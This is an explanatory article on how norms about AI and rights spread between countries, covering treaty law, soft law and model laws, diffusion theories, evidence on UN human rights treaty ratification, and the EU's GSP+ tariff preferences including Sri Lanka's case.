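# How norms on AI and rights spread between countries: ratification campaigns, model laws and coalitions of states

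## What AI rights norms are and how a norm passes from one country to another

AI rights norms are shared standards for how states or other actors ought to behave on questions of artificial intelligence (AI) and rights, whether or not a law backs them. The term covers both norms that protect people's rights where governments and companies use AI and norms that settle whether an AI system can itself have rights. No world legislature can impose either kind on every country, so a norm that begins in one place reaches others only if governments there adopt it, by joining a treaty, endorsing a non-binding text or copying a statute. Political scientists and international lawyers have studied that process for decades, mostly on older subjects such as votes for women and the treatment of the wounded in war. They disagree about which countries adopt norms first and why.

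### The two meanings

The Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, a treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, is an example of the first meaning, because the rights belong to humans and the duties fall on governments and on those who build or use AI. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) applied the same idea to engineering. They proposed that future AI systems should discard any plan likely to violate a person's negative rights, which are rights against outside interference, such as the right to life. A court-like body would settle doubtful cases. They chose human rights partly because a rule that has to hold in many countries needs values that many countries already share.

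US state laws that deny AI systems legal personhood (exclusion laws) belong to the second meaning. They count as rights norms because they settle whether AI systems have rights, as laws granting rights would.

The two kinds of norm can conflict. Mark Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, expects that AI systems with a right to free speech would challenge in court the rules that make companies label AI-generated content. A norm of the second kind would then weaken one of the first. The two kinds could also be combined. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave room in their scheme for the rights of digital minds, and omit them for now only because there is no worldwide consensus on protecting non-human beings.

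### Legal personhood

Legal personhood is the recognised capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Both humans and companies have it. The Dutch East India Company, for example, received it in 1602 and could then own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Brakel, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes personhood for AI, calls this form of personhood "thin". He uses "thick" for the form that adds political rights, chiefly free speech and the vote.

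Legal persons do not all have the same rights. American companies have constitutional protection for speech but cannot vote, and children cannot vote either, although they are full persons in law. Asking which rights a proposal would give an AI system is therefore usually more informative than asking whether it would make the system "a person".

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, draw a different distinction, between persons whom the law creates and persons whom the law recognises. A company is a created person, so a legislature can also end it, whereas a human being exists whatever the legislature does and has rights because of what human beings are. Rivers with "personhood" are created persons too, since the legal person is an organisation with duties towards the river. The distinction matters because the usual arguments for AI personhood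 support different kinds. People who want an AI system to sign contracts and pay for the damage it does are asking for something like a company, while those who think the system might suffer are asking the law to recognise a fact about it. Alexander and colleagues found that, wherever the law had ruled on the matter, it treated AI systems as objects, with neither kind of personhood.

### The life of a treaty

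A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, treaties can be equally binding whether they are called "conventions", "covenants" or "protocols". The rules for making treaties are in a treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980.

First, representatives negotiate a text. Adoption then formally fixes its form and content. This generally requires the consent of the states that took part, though a conference called for the purpose can adopt a text by two thirds of those present and voting. Some forums require consensus, so any participating state can block a decision, even one that a large majority supports.

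States then sign the treaty. For most important treaties, signing expresses support and entitles the state to ratify, but does not yet commit it to the treaty's obligations. In the meantime, the state must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Ratification is the later act by which a signatory accepts the obligations. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government obtain approval at home and pass whatever laws it needs. A state that never signed can join by accession, which has the same legal effect. According to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), the parliament, the crown, the head of state or some combination of them formally decides whether to ratify a human rights treaty, and the government then sends a signed instrument to the UN Secretary-General in New York. Treaties often stall before ratification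 because a foreign minister who can sign a treaty may lack the votes to ratify it.

When joining a treaty, a state may enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of some provision for that state. Reservations must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, other states may object to them, and some treaties forbid them. A declaration only clarifies how the state understands the text. Reservations bring in governments that would otherwise stay out, but they also mean that two parties to the same treaty may have different obligations.

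Entry into force is the date on which a treaty starts to bind, usually after a fixed number of states have ratified it. Negotiators sometimes add conditions, such as requiring ratification by states of a certain category. Even after that date, the treaty binds only the states that have consented to it.

A country's constitution determines how a ratified treaty takes effect in its domestic law. Judges in some countries can apply the treaty directly, but in others, including Britain, parliament must first pass a statute. Under the Vienna Convention, a government cannot use its own law to justify breaching a treaty, but local courts may still be unable to apply the treaty when a citizen brings a case. Monitoring also varies, from a committee that reads governments' reports on their own conduct to an international court that can rule against them.

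States can also leave a treaty. If it has a withdrawal clause, they follow it. If it has none, they can lawfully withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, or all the parties agree. A treaty does not lapse merely because withdrawals leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force.

### Soft law and model laws

Two other forms do not require ratification. The first is soft law, an agreed international text, such as a recommendation, that is not legally binding. Negotiators often call a text a "declaration" to signal that it states aspirations, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992. A government can endorse such a text without asking its parliament, so soft law is quick to adopt and can win near-universal support, but nobody can hold the government to it in court.

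Non-binding texts can gain legal force over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 had no binding force at first, but the United Nations guide cites it as a text whose provisions later became binding as customary law, the body of rules that grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory. On present evidence, it is doubtful that soft law on AI will follow that path, if only because so much of it is vague. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite a 2019 review of 84 lists of AI principles, of which 60 included avoiding harm and 47 included privacy. They complain that almost all such lists lack detail on what the terms mean or how to put them into practice.

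A model law is a ready-made statute that legislatures may adopt or adapt, such as the UN's 1985 model law on commercial arbitration. Once passed, it is national law enforced by local courts, so it may be more effective domestically than a treaty monitored by a weak committee. But passing it creates no obligation to other countries. A parliament can rewrite half of the text before passing it, and a later parliament can repeal it. Such rewriting also makes the spread of model laws hard to measure. Anyone can look up how many states have ratified a treaty, but counting adoptions of a model law requires deciding how much borrowed wording makes a law a copy.

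Foreign models appeal to governments partly because they are convenient. Simmons and Elkins (2004) write in *The Globalization of Liberalization* that a foreign model can give a government "a ready-made answer to ill-defined domestic pressure" for change. They were writing about economic policy, but the remark also fits a legislature that feels it must act on AI and has few specialists on its staff.

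### Why states adopt each other's norms

Many countries can pass similar laws at the same time without copying one another. A shared shock, such as a recession or a new technology, may push governments separately in the same direction, or they may simply want the same thing. Scholars use the word "diffusion" only for cases where one government's choice affects another's. Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* adds that diffusion is a process, which may or may not make countries alike.

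*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of the process, dividing it into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, people with strong convictions, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross, and promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protects medical staff and the wounded. He had to argue against an existing norm, since commanders regarded captured medics as spoils of war. If enough states are persuaded, a cascade begins, in which governments adopt the norm largely because others have. They want legitimacy and a sense of belonging, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the final stage, internalisation, people no longer debate the norm.

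Women's suffrage spread slowly at first and then quickly. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that adopted it before 1930 did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after that countries adopted it without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first, ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain.

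Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states have adopted them. A third was about twenty states in 1930 and would be about 64 of today's 193 UN members. They offer this threshold as a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. In their second example, they write that 124 states ratified the treaty against land mines in December 1997, but states only signed it that month. It entered into force in March 1999, after forty ratifications. A rush of signatures is weaker evidence of a cascade than a rush of ratifications.

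Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, as with countries that make a weapon the norm would ban. France and Britain, both producers of land mines, announced their support for the land mine ban in mid-1997, and the cascade followed although the United States stayed out. Petrova, who studied the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, argues that a norm can even take off *because* great powers oppose it, when campaigners and leading states actively promote it.

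Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement had much the same organisers as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it failed. Finnemore and Sikkink report one explanation, that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or promise equality before the law. Protection from dangerous AI fits that description fairly easily, but AI personhood fits only if one accepts an analogy between AI and people who were denied rights. This is presumably why the United Foundation for AI Rights, a campaign group, compares bans on AI personhood with laws that denied women the vote, and why Brakel attacks the comparison.

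Simmons and Elkins use a model from Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter that defines tipping precisely. Each government has a threshold, the share of other governments that must adopt a policy before it will do the same. Let F(p) be the share of governments willing to adopt when they expect a share p to do so. When F(p) is greater than p, more governments adopt than expected, which raises expectations and leads still more to adopt. When F(p) is less than p, adoption falls. It settles where F(p) = p. In their illustration, about 5 per cent of governments adopt even if they expect no others to, and about 15 per cent refuse even if they expect all others to adopt. The curve is S-shaped, so adoption can settle near the bottom or near the top, with the tipping point in between. Two equally good norms can therefore reach very different levels of adoption because one had more early support.

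Real adoption often follows a similar S-shaped curve over time. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* charts one for political and economic liberalisation, which started hesitantly, rose rapidly and then levelled off. But almost any kind of influence between states can produce that shape, so the curve alone cannot show what led them to change.

*International Law and State Socialization* (Goodman and Jinks 2005) distinguishes three ways a norm passes from one country to another, which are coercion, persuasion and acculturation. Coercion works through penalties and rewards, so the term "material inducement", used in the same scholars' later book, *Socializing States*, is more accurate. Examples include the near-universal sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War, which supported norms against chemical and biological weapons, and conditionality, where a benefit such as lower tariffs depends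 on joining or obeying a treaty. Persuasion changes what officials believe. In the clean-up of the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. In acculturation, officials conform to what the states around them do without really weighing the norm's content.

Goodman and Jinks illustrate acculturation with Britain and the Genocide Convention, drawing on a history by Brian Simpson. In 1948 the British government thought the treaty unnecessary because genocide was already a crime under international law. No other state was so dismissive, and an internal memorandum called the position "dangerously near unsupportable". That December the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned that refusing to support the text would leave Britain in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa. Britain voted in favour but did not ratify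 the convention until 1970. The United States had not joined, so Britain was under less pressure to conform, and the Home Office worried about extradition. A reservation would have solved the extradition problem, but the Foreign Office's legal adviser rejected one on principle.

The episode shows officials moved by embarrassment, which a theory of threats and arguments alone would miss. But it is a less pure example of acculturation than Goodman and Jinks suggest. Shawcross told the foreign secretary that the criticism would be "justified", which suggests he had considered the merits. Fear of a bad name can also be part of an ordinary calculation of interests, since Simmons and Elkins class reputation among the payoffs that governments calculate. Goodman and Jinks warn against generalising from one powerful and unusual state, and Balcerzak, reviewing their book, notes that they do not claim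 acculturation is the most effective mechanism.

Simmons and Elkins studied how countries opened their economies to foreign money and trade between 1967 and 1996. The changes clustered in certain years and regions more than chance would produce. One explanation was competition. When a country lifts its restrictions, it attracts investors, so rival governments that anticipate this do the same. Competition can also spread restrictions if rivals restrict. The other explanation was learning. A government short of information looks at countries that seem to have succeeded, as many in Asia looked at Japan in the 1970s and 1980s, or at countries with which it has close contact or a similar culture. The data supported competition and the influence of cultural peers. Simmons and Elkins read the peer effect as learning, a sensible search for relevant examples. Goodman and Jinks could read the same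 result as acculturation. The statistics do not distinguish between the two, which would require knowing whether officials looked at how the policy had worked before they copied it.

The remaining explanation is that joining a treaty is a credible commitment. Suppose a government has just replaced a dictatorship and promises never to torture anyone. Its citizens and neighbours have heard such promises before. They have more reason to believe this one if the government joins a treaty that lets an international court hear complaints and that later governments cannot easily leave, because breaking the promise would then do the government more harm. The government gives up some freedom in exchange for trust. This explanation works only for treaties that constrain governments. A government that plans to break its promise loses nothing by joining a treaty with no monitoring and easy withdrawal,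 so joining one proves little.

These explanations lead to different expectations about who joins early, and each would be in trouble if the record ran a certain way.

| Explanation | Who should join early | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm life cycle | Countries with strong campaigns at home, whether or not they are powerful | Pioneers without campaigns, or no change of pace after about a third of states have joined |
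| Coercion | Countries that depend on whoever offers the reward or threatens the penalty | Many joiners with nothing material to gain or lose |
| Persuasion | Countries whose officials and experts took part in the argument and changed their minds | Governments that join before anyone has discussed the content |
| Acculturation | Few at the very start; then countries whose peers have joined, above all those anxious about their standing | States that remain comfortably alone among their peers |
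| Learning | Countries in close touch with, or similar to, one where the rule seems to work | Copying before any results exist |
| Economic competition | Direct rivals, for trade and investment, of countries that have already moved | Rivals that ignore each other's choices |
| Credible commitment | Governments that mean to comply but whose word others doubt | Early joiners that others already trust, or that plan to break the rules |

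More than one row can apply to the same treaty. One country may join for a reward, and another because its neighbours have joined.

### Adoption and compliance

A government adopts a norm when it signs or ratifies a treaty or passes a statute, and complies when its conduct fits the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink keep the two apart because defining a norm by the behaviour it produces would make it impossible to ask whether the norm affects behaviour. They look instead for evidence of a norm in how states justify their actions. The United States stayed outside the land mine treaty and kept its mines in South Korea, but it felt it had to explain why, which is evidence that a norm against land mines existed.

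A state can accept a norm without joining the treaty that contains it, as Britain did with the ban on genocide for two decades. A government may also ratify a treaty because its neighbours have, and leave its policing unchanged. How a state came to join gives some hint of what it will do next. If it joined for a reward, its interest may fade once it has the reward, whereas officials who became convinced of the norm have a reason to obey it even when nobody is watching. A government that joined for appearances will attend to the visible parts first, such as setting up an agency or filing a report on time.

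A government may sincerely ratify a treaty and still lack the means to comply with it. A ministry without engineers, for example, cannot inspect an AI system. *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* lists capacity-building, along with force, incentives and persuasion, among the ways of moving officials from repression to following the rules.

High compliance among a treaty's members may also only reflect which states joined, because states tend to join treaties whose rules they already keep. To find out whether the treaty changed anything, researchers have to compare a country's conduct before and after it joined, then compare that change with any change in similar countries that stayed out.

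## The UN human rights treaties and what states gain by ratifying

The United Nations human rights treaties are the best place to test these explanations, because states have been joining them since the 1960s and the UN publishes the date of every ratification. The nine core treaties cover racial discrimination, civil and political rights, economic and social rights, discrimination against women, torture, children, migrant workers, enforced disappearance and disability. Every UN member has ratified at least one of the nine, and about 80 per cent have ratified four or more, according to UN Human Rights Office figures cited in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026).

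Such wide membership is puzzling. A government that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to raise tariffs in return. Hug and Wegmann (2012) note that human rights treaties lack this threat, since no state would respond to torture abroad by torturing people at home. Governments also gain little when another country treats its citizens well, and they may lose something by letting outsiders examine their own conduct. According to Nielsen and Simmons (2015), in *Rewards for Ratification*, the usual explanations are that governments ratify because nobody enforces the treaties and so ratifying has no downside, because other countries reward them with aid and trade, or because they want praise and acceptance.

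### The children's convention

Poland proposed a treaty on children's rights in 1978, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in November 1989. It covers almost everyone under 18 and includes protection against violence, schooling, health care and a child's right to be heard. Sixty-one states signed it on the day it opened for signature in January 1990. It entered into force that September, less than ten months after its adoption. The covenant on civil and political rights had taken almost ten years, though it needed 35 ratifications rather than 20.

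UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, did much to persuade states to ratify the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Its director, James Grant, was used to lobbying presidents in person for vaccination campaigns, and its staff in developing countries could raise the treaty with ministries they already worked with. Weeks after the convention entered into force, 71 heads of state and government promised at the World Summit for Children in New York to promote ratification. In 1993 a UN conference in Vienna set 1995 as the target for universal ratification, and by the end of that year more than 180 states had joined. The convention now has 196 parties, including every UN member except the United States.

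Acculturation could explain this speed, since few governments want to be the last to stand up for children. It could be explained just as well by joining having placed little burden on governments. The convention's expert committee reads governments' reports and makes non-binding recommendations, and until 2014 it could not hear complaints from individual children. Nielsen and Simmons class the treaty as "largely hortatory".

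Reservations made ratification even less demanding. Saudi Arabia excluded every article that conflicts with Islamic law, without naming any, and Iran reserved the right not to apply whatever it found incompatible with Islamic law. Britain kept its immigration rules outside the convention until 2008. Several European states objected to the sweeping reservations, but no court had the power to strike them out, and the reserving states remained parties. States therefore agreed on less than near-universal ratification suggests.

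The United States helped draft the convention and signed it in February 1995, a few weeks after Grant's death. No president has asked the Senate to vote on ratification, which would need a two-thirds majority. Opponents argue that the treaty would let an international committee question parents' decisions, especially those of parents who teach their children at home, and that family law belongs to the individual states. Until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2005, some states also executed people for crimes committed as minors, which the convention prohibits. The country ratified two optional protocols to the convention in 2002, on child soldiers and on the sale of children, so it does not object to child protection as such. Other countries ratified the convention without the United States because they can protect their own children whether or not it promises to do the same.

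The convention on discrimination against women (CEDAW) dates from 1979 and took about 21 months to enter into force. It has 189 parties, many of them with reservations as broad as those to the children's convention. The United States signed it in 1980 but has not ratified it. The torture convention of 1984 took two and a half years to enter into force and has about 175 parties, including the United States. It requires more of governments, which must make torture a crime and either prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory. Of the three treaties, the torture convention has the most exact duties and the fewest parties. This is what one would expect if governments weigh a treaty's obligations before joining, though three treaties are too few to prove that they do.

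### Whether ratification changes conduct

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway made the first large attempt to find out whether states behave better after ratifying human rights treaties. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Hathaway compared countries that had ratified each treaty with those that had not, then used regressions to allow for other differences between them. Ratifying states did not reliably have better records than comparable states that had not ratified, and for some treaties their records were worse. Hathaway argued that governments earn credit for the position they take by ratifying, and that weak monitoring lets them keep it whatever they do next.

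The study shows that ratification does not guarantee good conduct, but it cannot show that ratification makes conduct worse, because governments choose when to join. If a government ratifies to quiet its critics during a crisis, the crisis may explain the bad record that follows.

Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). They followed about 150 states from 1976 to 1999, using a scale of political killings, torture and imprisonment that researchers compile from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. States that had ratified more treaties were no less repressive, and were sometimes more repressive. But countries whose citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations scored better. They concluded that governments often ratify as window dressing, but that the treaties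 still give activists a standard to hold them to. The finding about citizens' ties has the same weakness as the one about treaties, since a government that is becoming less repressive also lets more such organisations in.

Most states that ratified the torture convention between 1987 and 2004 were not complying with it when they joined. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* reports that 81 per cent of states violated the convention in the year they ratified it. Among democracies the share was 78 per cent. These figures do not show whether those governments tortured less ten years later.

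In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons examined whether ratifying a treaty changes a government's conduct. She first modelled which states ratify, using features such as how hard a country's constitution makes ratification and whether its neighbours had joined, to isolate the part of ratification unrelated to a government's existing intentions. This works only if those features affect conduct through ratification alone, which is doubtful for neighbours, because a whole region may be growing less repressive at once.

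Simmons found that treaties matter through domestic politics. A treaty can put a reform on a government's agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court and give activists a public promise to organise around. Ratifying the torture convention was associated with less torture mainly in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship. Stable democracies already have most of the protections, and people in stable dictatorships cannot sue or protest. Hathaway, and separately Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, calculated averages across all countries, which can miss an effect confined to the middle group.

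Christopher Fariss then questioned the data that all these studies share. *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) points out that Amnesty International and the State Department now look for abuse in more places, and count more acts as abuse, than they did in the 1970s. A country that behaves exactly as it did in 1980 will therefore get a worse score today. Because treaty membership grew over the same years, the stricter scoring makes treaties look ineffective or harmful.

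Fariss's remedy was a statistical model that estimates an unobserved level of respect for rights, θ, for each country in each year. A country gets a particular score when its θ falls between two cut-points. For scores that researchers derive from the annual reports, the cut-points can move from year to year to allow for a tightening standard. For records of particular events, such as mass killings, the model keeps them fixed, on the assumption that historians apply the same standard to 1975 as to 2005. In the model's estimates, respect for rights improves from about 1980 onwards, and the association between ratifying the torture convention and good conduct is positive instead of negative.

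Fariss's result depends heavily on the records with fixed cut-points. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that most of the improvement comes from the decline of mass killing, which may be weak evidence about beatings in police stations. The result is also a correlation, so it does not show that the convention caused the improvement. But it removes the main support for the claim that ratification makes conduct worse. Simmons still makes the best case that treaties improve conduct, and it applies to countries where judges and activists have some room to act.

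### Whether other states pay for ratification

If treaties work through domestic politics, governments still need a reason to join them. Scholars had often assumed that other states reward ratification, and Nielsen and Simmons tested this assumption. Nobody can observe what leaders privately expect, but if the hope of rewards drives ratification, rewards should on average follow it, since governments would otherwise notice their absence and stop hoping for them.

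Nielsen and Simmons chose the treaties that seemed most likely to bring rewards: the covenant on civil and political rights, the torture convention, and an optional addition to each that lets individuals complain to the treaty's expert committee. A government that accepts complaints exposes itself to more scrutiny, so one might expect other states to reward it more.

Nielsen and Simmons then compared eleven-year windows, each covering the five years before a state ratified and the six years from ratification onwards. They matched each window with a similar one from a state that had not ratified, such as Bolivia between 1985 and 1995 for the torture convention. Matching was necessary because the states that joined the torture convention were already richer and freer than the rest, traded more and received less aid. They also held constant how governments treated people in practice, so that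 any reward they found would be for ratification itself. They looked mainly at rewards from states that already belonged to the treaty, as these have the clearest reason to encourage others.

| Change after ratification | Civil and political rights covenant | Its complaints protocol | Torture convention | Its complaints article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid per person over six years, from one donor | +$1.25, not significant | +$1.13, not significant | +$1.25, not significant | −$0.66, not significant |
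| Chance of a trade agreement with a treaty member within six years | +2.5 points | no significant change | no significant change | +2.6 points |
| Chance of an investment treaty with a treaty member within six years | −2.9 points | −8.7 points | no significant change | no significant change |

The aid data cover 120 developing countries between 1986 and 2010. Nielsen and Simmons ran 448 other versions of the aid analysis, and only 16 supported a reward. They did not treat this as proof that aid rewards do not exist. In a separate test, they set $2 per person over six years as the smallest reward worth counting, and could rule out a reward of that size only for the torture convention's complaints article. For the covenant, anything up to $2.74 remains possible. Each figure is for a single donor, so small sums from a dozen donors could add up to an amount that matters to a government's budget.

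Interviews with donor officials made it seem less likely that states are rewarded with aid for ratifying. Officials in Norway, which gives about 1 per cent of its national income in aid and has ratified more human rights treaties than any other country, denied that a recipient's treaty membership affected their aid decisions. The former head of the German foreign ministry's human rights department said that Germany urged states to ratify but did not tie aid to it. In this official's experience, pressing other states openly mostly satisfied the public at home.

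Nielsen and Simmons found a reward for ratification only in trade agreements. It was small and appeared for two of the four commitments, and trade itself did not grow after ratification. They leave the 8.7-point drop in the investment results unexplained, and no theory predicts that states will punish ratification. They say little about the investment estimate for the torture convention's complaints article, which is positive and just misses the usual threshold for significance. Together with the trade result, it hints that states may reward a commitment that exposes a government to complaints. But the investment estimate for the covenant's protocol, which also allows complaints, is negative.

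Ratifying human rights treaties brought countries little praise, just as it brought them little money. Nielsen and Simmons searched 34,335 European Union press releases from 1985 to 2010 and found 16 that praised countries for joining or carrying out a human rights treaty and 31 that criticised states for breaking one. They found no such praise in 3,625 US State Department briefings from 1991 to 2008. On 11 March 2002 the department commended Mexico's efforts against drug trafficking, but four days later it ignored Mexico's acceptance of the covenant's complaints protocol. Countries did not receive warmer language or more official visits in the year after they ratified. Data on 150 countries showed no drop in critical reports from Amnesty International either.

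These results are strong evidence against the idea that governments ratify to win praise, but weaker evidence against acculturation. A government that fears embarrassment, as Britain's did over genocide in 1948, wants to avoid being singled out, and it can achieve that by ratifying even if no one publicly praises the decision. Nielsen and Simmons measured what happens to states that join, but testing this explanation would require measuring what happens to states that stay out as the number of members grows.

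Nielsen and Simmons think the better explanations lie in domestic politics. A new democracy may join a treaty to protect its reforms from later governments, as the credible-commitment theory suggests. An autocrat may join as a concession to opponents. Augusto Pinochet ratified the torture convention within months of the first democratic vote under his dictatorship in Chile, and Simmons had earlier found that autocrats tend to ratify the covenant late in their time in office. Nielsen told MIT News that ratifying may be an attempt to appease a growing opposition "without giving away the throne". Nielsen and Simmons did not test these explanations and offer them as leads for further research.

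### GSP+, the EU's tariff cuts for ratification

The European Union openly rewards countries for ratifying treaties. It has charged developing countries lower tariffs since 1971 under its Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP). Since 2005, a branch of the scheme called GSP+ has offered further cuts to countries that ratify and apply a list of international conventions. Nielsen and Simmons did not measure the effect of GSP+. Their trade data cover agreements between two countries, whereas the EU grants these preferences on its own, and the data stop in 2007.

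The scheme's current law lapses at the end of 2026. Its successor, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the same basic bargain and sets out these steps:

1. The country must qualify for ordinary GSP. It loses that once the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle-income or richer for three years running, or some time after it gets an equally good trade agreement with the EU.
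2. It must depend on a narrow range of exports. The test is whether its seven largest product groups make up more than 75 per cent of its GSP-covered exports to the EU.
3. It must have ratified every convention on the list, without reservations that a convention forbids or that defeat its purpose. There must also be no sign of a serious failure to apply any of them.
4. It applies in writing and promises to stay in the conventions, carry them out, report to their expert committees and cooperate with EU monitoring.
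5. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines the request. If it agrees, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments object, the EU drops most duties on the listed products to zero.
6. The Commission reviews the country in three-year cycles, with at least one visit in each, and relies chiefly on what the conventions' own committees have concluded.
7. If the Commission has a reasonable doubt that the country is keeping its promises, it publishes a notice. The country then has up to three months to answer, and the burden of proof is on the country. The Commission decides within another three months, and a withdrawal applies six months after that.

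The sixth step gives the UN's expert committees a power they otherwise lack, because a country that ignores their recommendations may have to pay customs duty.

The reward can be large for a small economy. Cabo Verde avoided €12.0 million in duties under GSP+, compared with the €3.9 million it would have avoided under ordinary GSP, according to the European Commission's *Joint Report to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which covers 2023 to 2025. The difference is about €15 for each of the country's roughly half a million inhabitants. European importers keep part of that money, but it is still far above the $2 from a single donor that Nielsen and Simmons took as the smallest meaningful reward.

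### Sri Lanka's loss and recovery of the preferences

Sri Lanka entered GSP+ in 2005. In October 2008, as its army closed in on the Tamil Tigers at the end of the civil war, the Commission opened an investigation into whether the country was applying the covenant on civil and political rights, the torture convention and the children's convention. The government refused to take part. A year later the Commission reported that Sri Lanka had failed to put the three treaties into practice. In February 2010 the member states voted to withdraw the preferences from that August. In June the EU offered to extend them if the government committed in writing to a list of reforms. The government rejected the offer as interference in its affairs, and Sri Lankan exporters were left with the smaller tariff cuts of ordinary GSP.

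Sri Lanka was a party to all three treaties throughout but lost the preferences over its conduct, which shows that the EU sometimes enforces compliance as well as ratification. But the government accepted the loss, and nothing changed until voters replaced the president in January 2015. The new government applied again in 2016 with promises of reform, including replacing the Prevention of Terrorism Act, a 1979 law that allows long detention without trial. The EU restored the preferences in May 2017.

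Hiru News' *Sri Lanka receives Euro 139 million tax relief via GSP+ in 2024* reports that the GSP+ trade preferences saved the country €139 million that year, with clothing, rubber, processed food and machinery among the main gainers. The EU had restored the preferences on the strength of a promise to replace Sri Lanka's terrorism law, but nearly nine years later it was still negotiating over carrying out that promise. Capacity4dev's *Sri Lanka Enabling Environment Snapshot* records that the authorities used the law in February 2026 to arrest a former head of the state intelligence service, while a bill to replace it was still under discussion. Sri Lankan and EU officials meet regularly on these issues, and Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a working group on governance, human rights and the rule of law that met in May 2025.

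### What the preferences achieve

GSP+ has probably led some states to ratify treaties. El Salvador had long said its constitution ruled out two labour conventions on trade unions, but it ratified both in 2006, when it would otherwise have lost its place in the scheme. Pakistan joined the covenant on civil and political rights and the torture convention in 2010 with sweeping reservations, withdrew most of them in 2011 under European pressure, and entered GSP+ in 2014. In both cases the government did something specific that the EU had asked for, shortly before a deadline or an application, which is better evidence that the reward influenced it than a statistical average could give.

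GSP+ cannot explain the wider pattern of ratification. The children's convention had more than 180 parties ten years before the scheme existed. Only eight countries have GSP+ today: Bolivia, Cabo Verde, Kyrgyzstan, Mongolia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan. They sent €11.5 billion in goods to the EU under the scheme in 2024, of which €7.1 billion came from Pakistan. GSP+ is therefore compatible with the null results of Nielsen and Simmons, since trade preferences can bring in a few late ratifiers with a lot to sell even though most parties joined without them.

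Bangladesh has ratified all 27 conventions on the current list and those that the new law adds, according to the European Commission, although the EU does not require it to ratify any of them. As a least-developed country, it already pays no duty on its exports to the EU, except on arms. But the UN had scheduled it to leave the least-developed category in 2026, and if its government expected this, it had good reason to ratify early. The Commission estimates that the least-developed countries would together keep about €3.3 billion a year in tariff savings if they moved to GSP+, but only about €0.75 billion under ordinary GSP. Nielsen and Simmons's test would miss such a motive if the reward came more than six years after ratification.

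The main evidence on compliance is the Commission's own report. All eight countries stayed in all 27 conventions between 2023 and 2025 and entered no new reservations. Several passed laws against domestic violence, and Pakistan narrowed the scope of its death penalty and issued rules to apply its law against torture. But the Commission also found weak courts, restrictions on the press, reports of torture and persistent child labour across many of the eight. The report's evidence is too weak to support the Commission's claim that GSP+ is "a driver for improvement over time", because the report makes no comparison with similar countries outside the scheme and the Commission is grading a programme it runs.

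The EU rarely withdraws trade preferences. Sri Lanka is the only country that has lost GSP+ for human rights abuses. Belarus has lost its ordinary preferences completely, and Cambodia has lost part of the duty-free access it had as a least-developed country. The new law's preamble calls withdrawal a last resort, which is humane because garment workers would often be the first to suffer. But a government that knows this can safely discount the threat. The EU insists strictly on ratification, which is easy to check, but mostly settles for dialogue about conduct, which is harder to judge.

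### The rules from 2027

The Commission proposed the new law in September 2021, and negotiators reached a provisional deal only in December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Review of the Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP) Regulation*. Parliament approved the text in April 2026 by 459 votes to 127, with 70 abstentions, according to its *Generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026). The law applies from 1 January 2027 until the end of 2036, though duty-free access for the least-developed countries has no expiry date.

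| | Until the end of 2026 | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions a GSP+ country must ratify | 27 | 32 |
| Plan for carrying them out | Not required | Required, with indicative dates, and published |
| Violations for which any GSP country can lose preferences | Human rights and labour conventions | Environmental, climate and good-governance conventions as well |
| Urgent withdrawal for exceptionally grave violations | None | At most about eight months from notice to effect, against eighteen normally |
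| Refusal to take back own nationals | No effect on tariffs | Possible loss of preferences |

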